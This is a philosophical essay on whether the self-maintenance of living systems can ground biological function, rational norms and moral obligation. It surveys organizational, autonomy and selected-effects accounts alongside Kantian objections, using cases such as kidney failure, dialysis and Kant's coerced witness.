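# Whether biological norms of self-maintenance can ground rational and moral normativity

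## What grounding an ought in self-maintenance would have to show

Living things maintain themselves by taking in energy, repairing their parts and moving away from what would kill them, and they die when they stop. Many philosophers and theoretical biologists hold that this activity creates standards of success and failure that no observer or designer imposes. Some of them hope to explain on the same basis what a reasoner ought to believe and what a person ought to do. This is part of a wider project, "naturalizing normativity", which aims to show how oughts fit into the world that the natural sciences describe. Its opponents include followers of Immanuel Kant, who think that moral law cannot come from nature, and critics who doubt that even a bacterium has standards of its own.

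Suppose a bacterium is swimming in water where sugar is more concentrated in one direction. It keeps swimming while it heads towards more sugar, and when it heads towards less, it tumbles and sets off on a new course. It can go wrong by swimming on when it should tumble. It can also go wrong with every part working as usual, if the chemical that triggers its detectors resembles sugar but provides no nourishment.

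A bookkeeper multiplies 17 by 24, forgets to carry a one, writes 308 instead of 408, and goes back over the working. The reasoning could be bad even if the answer were right, because two mistakes can cancel out.

The example of the witness comes from Kant's *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). A ruler orders a man, on pain of immediate execution, to give false testimony against an honourable man the ruler wants to destroy. Kant thought the man might not dare to predict what he would do, but would have to admit that he could refuse. If he does refuse, he fails by the bacterium's standard about as badly as an organism can, but most people would think the failure would have been to lie.

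### Rocks, flames and cells

Self-maintenance is the activity by which a system helps to produce the conditions it needs to continue existing. Allen and Bickhard (2011), in *Normativity*, contrast it with the persistence of a rock, which can last for billions of years with no supply of energy. A candle flame is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, meaning that it goes out as soon as its energy supply stops. But the flame helps to maintain that supply. Its heat keeps the temperature above the point of combustion, melts wax so that it can rise up the wick, and creates a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries away waste. The flame can only burn, however, so it goes out if conditions change too much. A bacterium can make either of two moves, depending on where the sugar is. Allen and Bickhard call such a system "recursively self-maintenant" because it can vary how it keeps itself going.

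Defenders disagree about where in this series norms begin. Allen and Bickhard start with the flame, which on their account already has "a normative stake in its own existence". Barham (2011), in *Normativity, agency, and life*, starts with living things. Anyone who rejects the idea that a candle fails at something when it blows out will side with Barham, but then has to explain what a cell has that a flame lacks, and one extra move does not look like enough. One candidate is closure of constraints, where each structure that channels a cell's processes depends on others that the cell also produces.

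### Norms and imperatives

A norm is a standard by which something can go right or wrong, whether or not anyone is aware of it. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) contrasts a bacterium with a planet. It makes sense to say that a bacterium failed to climb a sugar gradient, but hardly any sense to say that a planet failed to follow its orbit, because if the planet turns up somewhere else, the mistake is in the astronomer's prediction. This thin notion of a norm covers Barham's examples "Plants must have water" and "Hearts should beat in sinus rhythm", which aren't commands to anyone. Ethics needs a thicker notion. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) says that moral standards make claims on people: "they command, oblige, recommend, or guide". Much of the dispute between the biologists and the Kantians is about whether the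 thick notion can legitimately be derived from the thin one. Some of it probably comes from using one word for both.

A hypothetical imperative is an ought that binds only given some end, such as "eat if you want to live". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that, for Kant, a person must have actually committed to the end, not merely wished for it. A bacterium commits itself to nothing, so "swim towards the sugar" at best resembles a hypothetical imperative. A person can commit to an end, but can also give it up. Kant's readers dispute the exact form of the rule, but on both of the main readings someone who gives up the end complies with it just as well as someone who takes the means. Kant did allow for an end that human beings cannot help having, but he identified it as happiness rather than survival.

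A categorical imperative is an ought that binds whatever one's ends are. Kant writes, "The maxim of self-love (prudence) only advises; the law of morality commands". In his example, a card player who loses may be annoyed at his own folly, but one who wins by cheating must despise himself, so he must be judging himself by something other than his winnings. The witness faces both kinds of ought. "Lie, if you want to live" is good advice, but "Do not lie" still applies however much he wants to live. The bookkeeper is harder to place. Her answer, 308, is wrong whatever she wants, but whether she ought to have checked it seems to depend on the consequences of getting the sum wrong.

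Unlike Kant, Barham counts moral oughts as instrumental too, since they also connect an end (doing one's duty, say) to a means, and takes "categorical" to mean that they outrank other oughts. This does not help someone who asks why duty should be their end in the first place. But Barham sets the moral ought aside and argues only about the prudential one.

Self-legislation is Kant's idea that a rational will answers to a law it gives itself, rather than one supplied by nature or other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to political self-government, where laws have legitimate authority over citizens only if they express the citizens' own will, as an occupying power's laws do not. Kant also calls self-legislation autonomy, a word that biologists use differently. Barandiaran and Egbert trace it to the Greek for "self" and "norm", and apply it to systems whose present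 organization determines their norms. For Kant, a will that takes its rule from a natural impulse is not autonomous, so a system that is autonomous in the biologists' sense would, if it had a will, lack autonomy in his. This difference doesn't settle who is right, but it means the shared word doesn't show that self-maintenance can ground rational or moral norms.

### What "ground" could mean

The claim that self-maintenance grounds the ought could mean that biological facts entail the ought (derivation), that the ought is a kind of biological norm (identity), or that only living things can be subject to oughts (precondition).

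Deriving an ought from self-maintenance faces an objection from David Hume, who noted that statements about what is the case do not seem to yield any conclusion about what ought to be. Bickhard (2008), in *The interactivist model*, sets out the standard version of the argument. If the premises contain only factual terms, any new term in the conclusion must be introduced by definition. Replacing each new term with its definition then leaves a purely factual conclusion. Bickhard disputes the replacement step because some definitions are implicit. The axioms of geometry, for example, fix the meaning of their terms through the relations among them and supply no phrase that could replace any one term. A logician may object that, by Beth's theorem, implicit definitions can do no more than explicit ones. Bickhard answers that the theorem does not hold for every combination of logic and model, and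 that even where it holds, the two kinds of definition match only in what they pick out.

Grant Bickhard all of that. It removes one argument against deriving an ought from the bacterium's chemistry. Somebody still has to produce the derivation.

An identity claim does not require that anyone could deduce the ought from the chemistry. The fact that the bacterium ought to tumble might simply be the fact that tumbling keeps it going. This view is attractive for the bacterium but harder to defend for the bookkeeper. Suppose the sum is her tax bill, and by writing 308 she saves a hundred, nobody ever notices, and she eats better for a month. She has still made a mistake in arithmetic. A defender can answer that the norm applies to the general habit of calculating correctly, which benefits her over a lifetime, and perhaps that works. It is much harder to see how the defender could explain the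 witness, whose refusal gets him killed. Either the refusal is a biological malfunction, or he is maintaining something other than his body.

Barham defends the precondition claim. He holds that only organisms are normative agents in a literal and underived sense, because they must act to stay in existence. The precondition claim could be true of the witness even if derivation and identity both fail. Perhaps only a living thing can owe anyone the truth, but the fact that the witness is alive does not settle what he owes. Conversely, a successful derivation for the bacterium would leave open whether something that is not alive could be subject to oughts on some other basis.

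It is easy to move from what a practice requires in general to what each person in it ought to do. Barandiaran and Egbert credit Kant with a way around Hume's problem of deriving an ought from an is, which is to derive norms from what makes a thing possible rather than from what it happens to be. One of their examples is that truthfulness is a norm of speech because communication would be impossible if everybody lied all the time. But communication only requires that people mostly tell the truth. One lie told under threat of death would not make it impossible, so the person threatened needs some further reason to be honest.

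### The argument and four tests for it

The full argument from self-maintenance to morality goes roughly like this:

1. The way a living thing is organized gives a standard by which its parts and activities can go right or wrong.
2. The organism itself sets this standard and follows it.
3. Norms of reasoning follow from norms of this kind.
4. Moral norms follow too.

One can accept the early steps of the argument without the later ones. Barandiaran and Egbert work on steps 1 and 2, and do not commit themselves to the view that human agency is just a more complex version of a cell's. Others go further. In *On nature and normativity*, their introduction to a collection of essays, Moss and Nicholson (2012) report that Wayne Christensen's contribution uses thought experiments to extend an account of biological function to the reasons on which people act. The word "follow" in steps 3 and 4 needs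 scrutiny. If the early steps establish an identity and the last one only a precondition, the argument has shifted from one claim to another, and still gives the witness no reason to tell the truth.

To ground an ought, a standard has to make error possible, belong to the system it applies to, be one that the system can respond to, and keep its authority when someone questions it.

Leaving room for error is hard. Korsgaard draws this lesson from Thomas Hobbes, who rested the sovereign's authority on the power to punish. If obligation comes from that power, then there was no obligation in cases where the power fails, and "a crime I get away with is no crime at all". The same problem arises if reasons get their authority from the strength of a desire, since people would then always do what they have reason to do. It can also arise for biological norms. If the norm for a bacterium is whatever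 its machinery in fact does, it cannot err. If the norm is just to stay alive, the bacterium can fail only by dying, and it cannot then correct the failure. Barandiaran and Egbert consider making room for failures that an organism can recover from one of the central problems of the field.

They use a coffee machine to illustrate the question of whose standard it is. The machine can break, but its designers and users determine what counts as broken, and the same machine can be useless for one purpose and fine for another. The bacterium seems different, because running out of sugar is bad for it even if nobody wants anything from it. The witness who refuses the ruler's order also fails to meet a standard, but that standard is the ruler's rather than his own.

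The account would also have to show how much capacity to respond an ought requires. A flame can do nothing about a draught. The bacterium responds to the direction of the sugar and to little else, so in the lookalike chemical it would move steadily towards starvation with no sign available to it that anything was wrong. Allen and Bickhard think a frog can do more. It may have to choose between catching a fly and dodging a predator, and if the flick of its tongue fails, the failure is available to it as feedback. The bookkeeper can do more still, since she can look at her working and see a mistake as a mistake. Philosophers who tie reasons to conscious deliberation would count only the bookkeeper and the witness. Barham finds that too strict and gives the example of a cat that goes to the kitchen for milk. The cat's reason looks much like that of a person who goes in for a glass of water while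 thinking about something else.

The hardest thing to show is that the ought has authority. Korsgaard separates explaining why people have moral practices from justifying the claims those practices make on them, which she calls "the normative question". Bernard Mandeville suggested, ironically, that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. She thinks this is not unreasonable as an explanation, but that nobody who believed it would go on making sacrifices for virtue. In the 1996 book version of her lectures, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Normativity and Motivation* (2017), she applies the same point to biology. Suppose that right actions are the ones that preserve the species, and that evolution has given people strong instincts to perform them. Someone who is hiding Jews in the house when the Nazis come to the door, and who knows that the urge to protect the Jews comes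 from such an instinct, might well ask why they should risk death for the species that produced the Nazis.

The witness is worse off than that. Preserving the species might at least recommend courage now and then. His own self-maintenance recommends the lie.

A defender could reply that the bacterium never asks why, so questions of authority arise only at steps 3 and 4, where there is somebody to ask them. They could add that justification has to stop somewhere. The philosopher H. A. Prichard thought it a mistake to ask "Why should I be moral?" because every answer is either circular or irrelevant, and a biologist could say the same about asking why one should stay alive. Korsgaard objects that Prichard refuses the question instead of answering it. Her objection seems right about the witness, who can accept every biological fact about himself and still want to know why those facts should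 decide what he says in court.

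## Deriving a standard from how an organism is organized

Biological norms can bind the witness only if there are such norms. The usual test case is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. An account of function has to explain why a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning, while one that pumped silently would not be.

On the standard selected-effects account, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured parts of its kind in the past. Ancestral animals whose hearts pumped blood well left more offspring than those whose hearts pumped badly, while the noise hearts make gave no advantage. A heart that cannot pump malfunctions because it cannot do what explains why hearts exist.

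If that account of functions is complete, self-maintenance does not ground even the standard for a working heart, because the standard comes from how the animal's ancestors fared. So defenders of self-maintenance start by attacking that account.

### Complaints about history

Suppose a freak accident produced a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living dog. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, a leading defender of the selected-effects account, accepts that the copy's parts would have no functions, because the copy has no ancestors. Christensen and Bickhard (2002), in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, think this is a serious problem. The copy's heart would pump exactly as well as the dog's, so on this account having a function makes no difference to what a heart does. They call such functions "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have no effects.

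A selectionist need not be troubled by this. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, even if its origin can't be detected in the paper. Christensen and Bickhard admit that how persuasive the example is depends on whether one already thinks functions should be causal properties.

Christensen and Bickhard also argue that the selectionist account of norms is circular. Selection can only favour a mutation that is useful to the organism, they say, and calling something useful already implies that it is good in some way, so norms cannot originate in selection. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the selectionist can drop the word "useful" and say that animals with the mutation left more offspring, which is just a fact about numbers. Christensen and Bickhard themselves explain usefulness by a causal fact, that a process helps to keep the organism going. If leaving more offspring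 is too plain a fact to be a norm, staying in existence seems to be too.

Christensen and Bickhard's complaint about the severity of failure is harder to answer. Heart failure kills a monkey, while mild short sight might make it lose some fruit and status, or do it no harm if it has powerful friends and learns to rely on its hearing. The selected-effects account classes both as failures to do what selection favoured, and has no measure of how serious each one is. A selectionist could rank failures by how strongly selection favoured each trait. Christensen and Bickhard reply that this ranking is not part of the account as it stands, and that it would measure how much the failure mattered for the monkey's ancestors rather than for the monkey itself.

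They add that selection is a poor guide to the functions of parts with several jobs. Passengers on long flights can get blood clots in their legs because blood circulates poorly in people who sit still, and walking helps to move it. To decide whether pumping blood is a function of the calf muscles, a selectionist has to find out whether selection ever favoured calves for doing so, but someone studying how circulation works can include the calves without answering that question.

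### Autonomy

Christensen and Bickhard start instead with the whole system. They call a system autonomous if it holds together as a unit and does work that creates the conditions for doing so. Splitting a rock produces two smaller rocks, but when a cell is split at an arbitrary point, both halves usually fall apart into their chemicals because the cut has stopped the processes that kept the cell in one piece. On their account, a process is useful if it contributes to the system's autonomy.

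They illustrate the idea with a system of three processes, each of which can run only while the other two stay within a certain range. In an animal, the heart keeps the cells' metabolism going by delivering nutrients and removing waste. Metabolism powers the heart, along with the breathing and eating that supply metabolism. A failure is therefore more severe when more processes depend on the one that failed. Heart failure is lethal because everything in the body depends on metabolism, which depends on circulation. Blurred vision is less severe because it directly affects only the coordination of sight and movement.

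This account handles the monkey case well. But it explains what it takes for a process to serve a function, and Christensen and Bickhard say little about what it takes for a part to have a function, though they think history may play a role.

### Closure and the three conditions

In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) explicitly define function without appealing to history. Their definition rests on the idea of closure of constraints. Theorists use "constraint" for something that channels a process without being altered by it, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a chemical reaction. The cell has to make its enzymes, and it needs other enzymes to do so. Closure of constraints holds when each constraint in a set depends on at least one of the others and makes at least one of the others possible.

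In 2009 Mossio and his co-authors used a looser notion, "organizational closure", which covers any system where a large-scale pattern and the small-scale activity beneath it sustain each other. A pan of liquid can have it. With enough heat from below, the liquid organizes itself into rotating cells. The molecules' movement makes up each cell, and the cell determines which way its molecules turn. A candle flame has organizational closure too. Mossio and colleagues argue from closure to norms roughly as follows:

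1. The system's activity helps to produce the conditions that the system needs in order to exist.
2. So the system will cease to exist unless it behaves in certain ways.
3. So its own activity matters to the system itself, whatever any observer thinks.
4. So behaving in those ways is what the system is supposed to do.

The first three lines can be read as purely causal if "matters" just means "makes a difference to whether the system exists". The last line adds "supposed to", and some critics deny that a condition for existing amounts to an ought. Mossio and colleagues identify the norms of the system's activity with the conditions of its existence, rather than deducing the norms from facts. Hume's objection therefore does not apply directly, but they still need to give a reason to accept the identity.

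The argument also applies to flames, but hardly anyone thinks that a flame has parts with functions. Mossio and colleagues agree that it doesn't. A flame contains many kinds of molecule, but they all contribute to a single pattern, so we can't say what each is for. Mossio and colleagues also imagine a chemical system made up of one kind of catalyst that produces copies of itself, which has no functional parts either. If some of the catalysts start producing a membrane that keeps the raw materials concentrated, the system then makes two kinds of structure that help to maintain it in different ways, and each has a function. They call this organizational differentiation.

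A part has a function, on their definition, if and only if:

1. it contributes to maintaining the organization of the system it belongs to;
2. that organization helps to produce and maintain the part;
3. the system is organizationally differentiated.

The heart meets this definition because its pumping helps maintain the body, by carrying nutrients and waste and helping to stabilize temperature and acidity. The body in turn grows the heart and keeps it alive, and it also makes many other structures that do other jobs. Oxygen, food and gravity also help maintain the body, but the body does not make them, so Mossio and colleagues call them useful rather than functional. Later versions of the definition replace the differentiation requirement with closure, meaning a web of constraints that maintain one another.

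A part can have a function even if the organism can survive without it, as eyes do in humans. Mossio and colleagues explain this with "regimes of self-maintenance", the different ways an individual could be organized without dying or ceasing to be a member of its class. In a sighted person's regime, finding food and getting around depend on vision, so someone who loses their sight has to shift to another regime. Circulation, by contrast, is required in every human regime.

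The definition is broad. A nose warms and moistens air, and in a regime that includes spectacles it also holds them up, which Mossio and colleagues count as a secondary function. Even the thumping of the heart may have a secondary function once doctors listen to it. So whether thumping is only a side effect of pumping or also has a function depends partly on whether doctors use stethoscopes.

### How a kidney can fail

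A standard has to allow for error, which this definition has difficulty doing. A kidney that filters nothing contributes nothing, so it fails the first condition. It therefore seems to have no function and cannot be malfunctioning. Mossio and colleagues answer that functions belong to types of part within a class of systems. Human kidneys filter blood, so a human kidney that doesn't is defective. This answer works only if something other than filtering makes the organ a kidney.

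Saborido and Moreno (2015), in *Biological pathology from an organizational perspective*, put the function in what the rest of the organism presupposes. The other organs can only carry on as they do if the blood gets filtered at a certain rate, and that remains true when the kidneys stop filtering it. Saborido and Moreno say that a part malfunctions when:

1. the rest of the organism presupposes that the part has some effect, within a certain range;
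2. the part cannot achieve the effect within that range;
3. the organism's regulatory system reacts to the failure;
4. the reaction does not fully make up for it.

They use the example of a narrowing aortic valve, through which blood leaves the heart. The opening normally measures three to four square centimetres, and narrowing has virtually no effect on blood flow until less than a third of the normal opening is left. Then the pressure in the heart's main pumping chamber has to rise above the pressure in the artery to force the blood through. With an opening of 0.6 square centimetres, the pressure difference can reach 70 millimetres of mercury. The chamber wall thickens to compensate, and the patient may feel normal for years. On this account, the valve has an abnormal structure during those years but does not yet malfunction.

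A patient whose kidneys are both slowly failing meets all four conditions. The rest of the body presupposes clean blood, and the kidneys cannot clean it fast enough. The body reacts, partly by making the surviving filtering units work harder, but this does not make up for the loss, so waste builds up.

When the patient goes on dialysis, a machine cleans their blood a few times a week. The machine helps keep the patient alive, but the patient's body did not make it, so under the 2009 definition it is useful but has no biological function. Read literally, Saborido and Moreno's conditions imply that the kidneys still malfunction, because the body's own reaction still falls short. Christensen takes a different view of hearts, writing that if an artificial heart takes over the pumping, "the dysfunction goes away". By the same reasoning, the patient's kidneys would stop being dysfunctional whenever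 the machine was doing its job. That would be odd, since the patient needs the machine because their kidneys have failed.

Ney's (2025) version, in *Bio-Constructivism*, leads to another odd result. Ney holds that a part malfunctions only if its failure makes the organism worse at maintaining itself, so someone who puts on thicker clothes in cold weather does not have a faulty system of temperature control. If clothes count towards self-maintenance, it is hard to see why machines should not. Dialysis patients' kidneys would then be malfunctioning only because current machines are not good enough.

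Saborido and Moreno's account faces its own problem when one of a patient's kidneys dies and the other grows to take over its work. They say that if the body compensates completely, the malfunction disappears. Their account then implies that nothing is wrong with the dead kidney, even though it does nothing.

### Failure as a matter of viability

In *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, Barandiaran (2025) objects that accounts like this are both too narrow and needlessly complicated. He mainly targets the version in Moreno and Mossio's 2015 book, in which a part malfunctions if the regulatory system shifts the body into a new regime and the part cannot adjust, as when a coronary artery cannot widen enough when danger makes the heart race. But if the artery is so stiff that it restricts flow even at rest, the body has not shifted regime, so by this definition the artery is not malfunctioning.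 A nervous system that fails to signal the danger cannot be malfunctioning either, unless some higher regulator was supposed to switch it on.

Saborido and Moreno's conditions handle the stiff artery better, since the body may well react to it at rest, but they don't help with the silent alarm. If a malfunction requires a regulatory reaction, then fewer problems count as malfunctions as regulation fails more completely.

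Barandiaran thinks his opponents need two levels of norms only because they treat having a function as all or nothing. If a part either keeps the organism alive or doesn't, then every part of a living organism is working properly, and it takes a second level of norms to explain how a part could work badly. But bodies adjust heart rates, hormone levels and the speed of chemical reactions by degrees, usually without switching regime.

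He measures failure by viability, the range of conditions within which a system can go on maintaining itself. His simplest model has two quantities, a cell's store of metabolites, *A*, and its food supply, *F*. If *F* stays below about 4 in the model's units, *A* falls to zero and the cell dies, however well stocked it was. With more food, a cell that starts with enough *A* settles at a stable level, but a very lean cell still dies even with *F* at 7. So a living cell can be in one of three regions:

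- **Viable:** it will survive if the food supply stays as it is.
- **Precarious:** it will die unless the food supply rises fast enough.
- **Terminal:** it will die however much food arrives.

For each state in the precarious region, there is a slowest steady increase in food that would still save the cell. In symbols,

*n*(*A*, *F*) = the smallest *c* such that the cell avoids the terminal region if *F* rises at the constant rate *c*.

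Barandiaran calls the whole set of these values the normative field. A well-stocked cell with little food coming in needs that supply to increase only slowly, while a cell close to starvation needs it to increase quickly. The field doesn't depend on there being a safe region. If the cell would burst from overeating before it reached a stable level, it would have to keep swinging between too much and too little, and the field would still specify what it needed at each moment.

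Barandiaran says that a part functions properly when its effects correlate positively with the field. This criterion is too broad on its own, because a part that acts in the right direction but too slowly also meets it. He corrects for this by distinguishing three kinds of failure. A system for controlling body temperature is subfunctional if it warms a cold body too slowly, malfunctional if it cools a cold body or acts at random, and nonfunctional if it does nothing. So an organism can fail by degrees and recover.

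Barandiaran also has a reply about the single kidney. Doing the work of two kidneys strains the surviving one, and over the years its filtering units can scar. The compensation therefore reduces viability, so something is wrong with the dead kidney after all. If the surviving kidney never wore out, Barandiaran would point out that the body has arteries, veins and ureters for two kidneys. That seems a weak reason for calling a kidney defective if its absence never harms the patient.

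Whether a dialysis patient's kidneys are dysfunctional during a session depends on whether the machine counts as part of the system. Barandiaran works out what a part ought to do by holding the rest of the system fixed and asking what the part must contribute. If the rest includes the machine, the kidneys have nothing to do during a session, and he allows that an idle part is dysfunctional only when it has to operate. They become dysfunctional again between sessions, when waste builds up. If the machine is left out, they are dysfunctional throughout, which is surely the right answer. A defender can justify leaving it out by pointing out that the patient's body neither makes nor maintains it, but that reason comes from the 2009 definition, and the viability model alone does not supply it.

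Even with the boundary settled, the field only specifies what the organism needs, not which part is failing to provide it. For example, waste can build up because the kidneys are damaged or because a weak heart sends them too little blood. Barandiaran suggests varying each part's activity, within the limits of what it could physically do, to see which change would meet the need. He accepts that how to determine which part is at fault still needs to be worked out.

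### Functions everywhere

Justin Garson, a philosopher who defends a version of the selected-effects account, objects that organizational accounts assign functions to far too many things. Someone who has had panic attacks may anxiously watch for a racing heart or shortness of breath, and the watching can bring on another attack, so the disorder helps to sustain itself. Similarly, a person's body fat can make exercise unpleasant, so they exercise less and keep the fat. Neither panic disorder nor discouraging exercise looks like something a body is supposed to do.

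Defenders of the organizational account reply that a process must do more than keep itself going to have a function. If the self-maintaining system is the loop of watching and panicking, it lacks the required differentiation, because it does not make the heart, lungs and brain it depends on. If the system is the whole person, the panic has to help maintain the person, and it usually does the opposite. Likewise, fat can have the function of storing energy, because that helps to maintain the body, but putting someone off exercise does not help and so is not a function of fat.

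This answers the simple version of the charge. But Mossio and colleagues also count a contribution if a *particular* organization would not exist without it, even though the person could live in some other way. They need this criterion to give eyes a function. A person with panic disorder, though, may work from home, shop when the streets are empty and let a partner do the driving, and that way of living would not exist without the disorder. The criterion may therefore give the disorder a function in that life, as it gives eyes a function in a sighted one.

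A defender needs to distinguish a regime that depends on a part to keep going from one that merely took shape around it. Viability might do this, although differentiation does not. A sighted person who loses their eyes is in more danger until they learn to live differently. If the panic disorder goes away, the housebound routine collapses, but the person is no closer to death and is probably better off.

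Awkward cases would remain. Barandiaran imagines a farmer who gives extra food to brown-eyed rabbits because their eyes unconsciously remind her of an old girlfriend. He denies that the eyes have the function of charming farmers, because the rest of the organism must presuppose a function. Yet if a rabbit grew up on the extra food and its metabolism came to need it, the rest of the rabbit would seem to presuppose that effect. Likewise, panic disorder might save someone's life by keeping them indoors during an epidemic. Mossio and colleagues say that how often a contribution occurs is irrelevant to whether it is functional, so they can't dismiss such a case as a fluke.

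The charge has more force against Christensen and Bickhard, who count species and cities as autonomous systems. A protection racket might help maintain the arrangements in a city that keep the racket in business. Mossio and colleagues leave open whether anything nonliving could qualify in principle, but say that all known cases are living things.

They also deny that the water cycle has functions, because it lacks differentiation. The philosopher Michael Ruse had used the cycle to show that a circular process does not create functions just by being circular. Their reason is hard to accept as it stands, since clouds and rivers seem to be different structures that contribute in different ways. Closure of constraints gives a better reason, because a constraint must remain intact through the process it affects, as an enzyme does in a reaction, and a cloud turns into rain.

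### What history still explains

Selectionists can deny that the rabbit's brown eyes have the function of charming farmers, or that panic disorder has the function of keeping people at home, provided that selection never favoured either trait for that effect. They can also distinguish the nose's function from its usefulness for holding up spectacles. Ovaries and testes pose no difficulty for selectionists, but organizational theorists have to look for a larger self-maintaining system that includes the offspring, because these organs do little to keep the individual alive.

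The selected-effects account also explains where parts come from. Garson, in *Functions and Populations*, points out that biologists often use statements about function to explain why a trait exists or has the form it does. Mossio and colleagues say that the heart is there because it pumps, since without the pumping the body would die, including the heart. That explains why an adult still has a heart. But an embryo has to build its heart before the heart can pump, and selection can help explain why it does. Garson adds that the account is a foundation for work on disease and representation, though Bickhard has tried to explain representation by self-maintenance instead.

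Explaining malfunction is supposed to be another of the account's strengths, but Paul Sheldon Davies has argued that historical accounts cannot allow for it. If an organ must be able to do what selection favoured kidneys for in order to be a kidney, then an organ that cannot do it isn't a kidney at all, so it can't be a defective one. The organizational account faces much the same puzzle. In *Malfunction defended*, Sullivan-Bissett accepts that historical accounts need adjusting and proposes two conditions for belonging to a functional kind that are meant to allow for defective members.

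Ancestry seems the natural place to find such a condition. A lump of kidney tissue that has never filtered anything and has no working connection to the rest of the body has no function in the body's present organization. If it is a failed kidney rather than a harmless lump, that is probably because of its ancestry.

For biology, it may be best to keep both accounts, using history to identify the parts and present organization to measure how their failures affect the organism. Christensen and Bickhard are close to this view. Combining the accounts is less satisfactory for someone who hopes to ground an ought, because a standard that comes from ancestry doesn't obviously belong to the organism it applies to. A kidney patient can reasonably ask why it should matter to them what their ancestors' kidneys did, though they are less likely to ask why the waste in their own blood matters.

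## Whether the needs of survival amount to an ought, and whose survival counts

Waste left in a kidney patient's blood matters because it will kill the patient. Defenders of the organizational account think this already gives the kidneys a standard. The kidneys must filter the blood or the patient will die, so they ought to filter it. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) state the argument more generally in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, writing that a self-maintaining system "must behave in a specific way, otherwise it would cease to exist".

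The argument has a problem because "must" has two uses. A snowman must stay below freezing or it will melt, but it does nothing wrong by melting. A night watchman must stay awake in a different sense, because he does something wrong if he falls asleep, even on a night when no burglar comes. The argument starts with the first use and ends with something closer to the second.

### The sun and the rain

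Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, looks for the step that turns a fact about what a system needs into a standard for its parts. He begins with a case where one thing simply depends on another:

1. Rain can exist only if the sun warms a body of water enough.
2. So if the sun did not warm the water, there would be no rain.
3. So the sun's function, what it ought to do, is to warm the water.

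The first two lines are true regardless of what any observer thinks, but hardly anyone would accept the last. The sun even resembles the "constraints" of the organizational account, since it makes evaporation possible without being altered by it. Corti argues that if dependence alone could produce an ought, it would produce one for the sun.

A defender will reply that the sun does not depend on the rain, whereas the parts of a cell depend on each other. So Corti runs the argument again with mutual dependence. Call the parts A and B, and think of them as two enzymes:

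1. B can exist only if A does its work.
2. A can exist only if B does its work.
3. So if either stopped working, both would disappear.
4. So each of them ought to do its work.

The first three lines are still causal, and the fourth adds something they do not contain. Corti grants that closure of constraints makes organisms special and that biologists may need it to describe and explain them. But he denies that it yields norms, since a condition can arise inside a system without being a norm for that system.

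This seems right as a point about deduction. But the mutual dependence in closure does give a plausible answer to whose standard it would be, if there were one. If the sun cooled, the rain would stop, but the sun would be no worse off without it. If an enzyme stops working, though, the cell that made it may fall apart, and the enzyme with it.

Selectionists sometimes argue that hearts ought to pump because selection explains why they do. A defender of the organizational account could make the same argument from closure, which explains why an adult's heart is still there. Corti answers that both explanations consist entirely of causes. He takes this to be the real lesson of Garson's panic disorder example. In his view, the account attributes too many functions because it lacks a step from causes to an ought, so a tighter definition would not solve the problem.

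His argument does not apply to the version that Mossio and colleagues prefer, where norms are conditions of existence, just as water is H₂O. People accept that water is H₂O because it explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does, not because the formula follows from the meaning of "water". The identity between norms and conditions of existence would likewise have to explain why a failing kidney is *failing*, rather than just doing something that ends in death.

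### What "existence" could mean

Corti tries several readings of "existence" to see whether the argument looks weak only because the word is vague. If it means generation, an enzyme ought to work because otherwise the cell would not go on producing it. If it means maintenance, the enzyme ought to work because otherwise it would not last. Both reasons are causal facts, so the same gap between fact and ought remains, whether the thing that would stop existing is a single part or the whole organism.

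The remaining reading is more abstract. Some defenders follow the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen in treating closure as a timeless pattern of relations. Their claim is then that nobody could conceive of the part as that kind of part outside the pattern. Corti compares the concept of a wife, which makes no sense without the concept of a spouse. That is a rule about using the word, and it implies nothing about how a wife ought to behave. The claim is also trivial, because it follows from the theory's own definitions of "constraint" and "closure".

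Barandiaran defends something close to the abstract reading. He suggests that norms are conditions of possibility in Kant's sense, which an organism's parts must already have satisfied for it to be here now. His version has much more content than the wife example, since his model specifies how fast a cell's food supply has to rise to save it. But precise figures are available for a bath too. If it holds 100 litres and leaks 5 a minute while the tap supplies 3, it will be empty in 50 minutes unless someone opens the tap further. That figure is objective, but there is nothing wrong with an empty bath unless somebody wants to wash. Barandiaran would point out, correctly, that a bath does not produce itself, but this reply brings back the argument about enzymes A and B. Even if an organism's survival shows that its parts have met the conditions so far, it does not follow that they ought to meet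 them tomorrow.

### Ways to fill the gap

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Corti. He suggests some ways forward himself, but each has a drawback.

The easiest way to get an ought from the needs of survival is to stipulate one. A theorist can define "ought" in physiology as "is needed for the system to keep itself going" and defend the definition by what it helps to explain. Corti compares this with Ruth Millikan's approach to functions, which relies on theoretical definitions. Doctors do much the same if they define a fever as a temperature above 38°C. Whether a patient has a fever is then a matter of fact, even though people chose the threshold.

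Biology may need nothing more than this. Saying that kidneys ought to filter blood summarizes much of what will go wrong if they don't. But Corti asks how objective a stipulated norm would be, and the fever example suggests that the facts determine who meets the standard without making it a standard. That is less than defenders promised. Such a norm also wouldn't help Kant's witness, who could accept a physiologist's claim that he ought, by definition, to do whatever keeps him alive and still refuse to lie.

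Another option is to add the missing premise, that existing is good for the organism. Corti suspects that people already assume something like this without noticing, since they generally care more about the end of a living thing than about the end of a shower. The philosopher Peter McLaughlin adds the premise openly. On his definition, as Saborido and colleagues report it, an effect of a part is its function only if the effect benefits some system and, by benefiting that system, helps to produce or reproduce the part. He argues that if an organism's characteristic activity is to reproduce itself, which includes constantly rebuilding its own body, then whatever is good for that activity is good for the organism. McLaughlin doesn't require the system to be alive, and allows that a non-organic system that reproduced itself could also have a good of its own.

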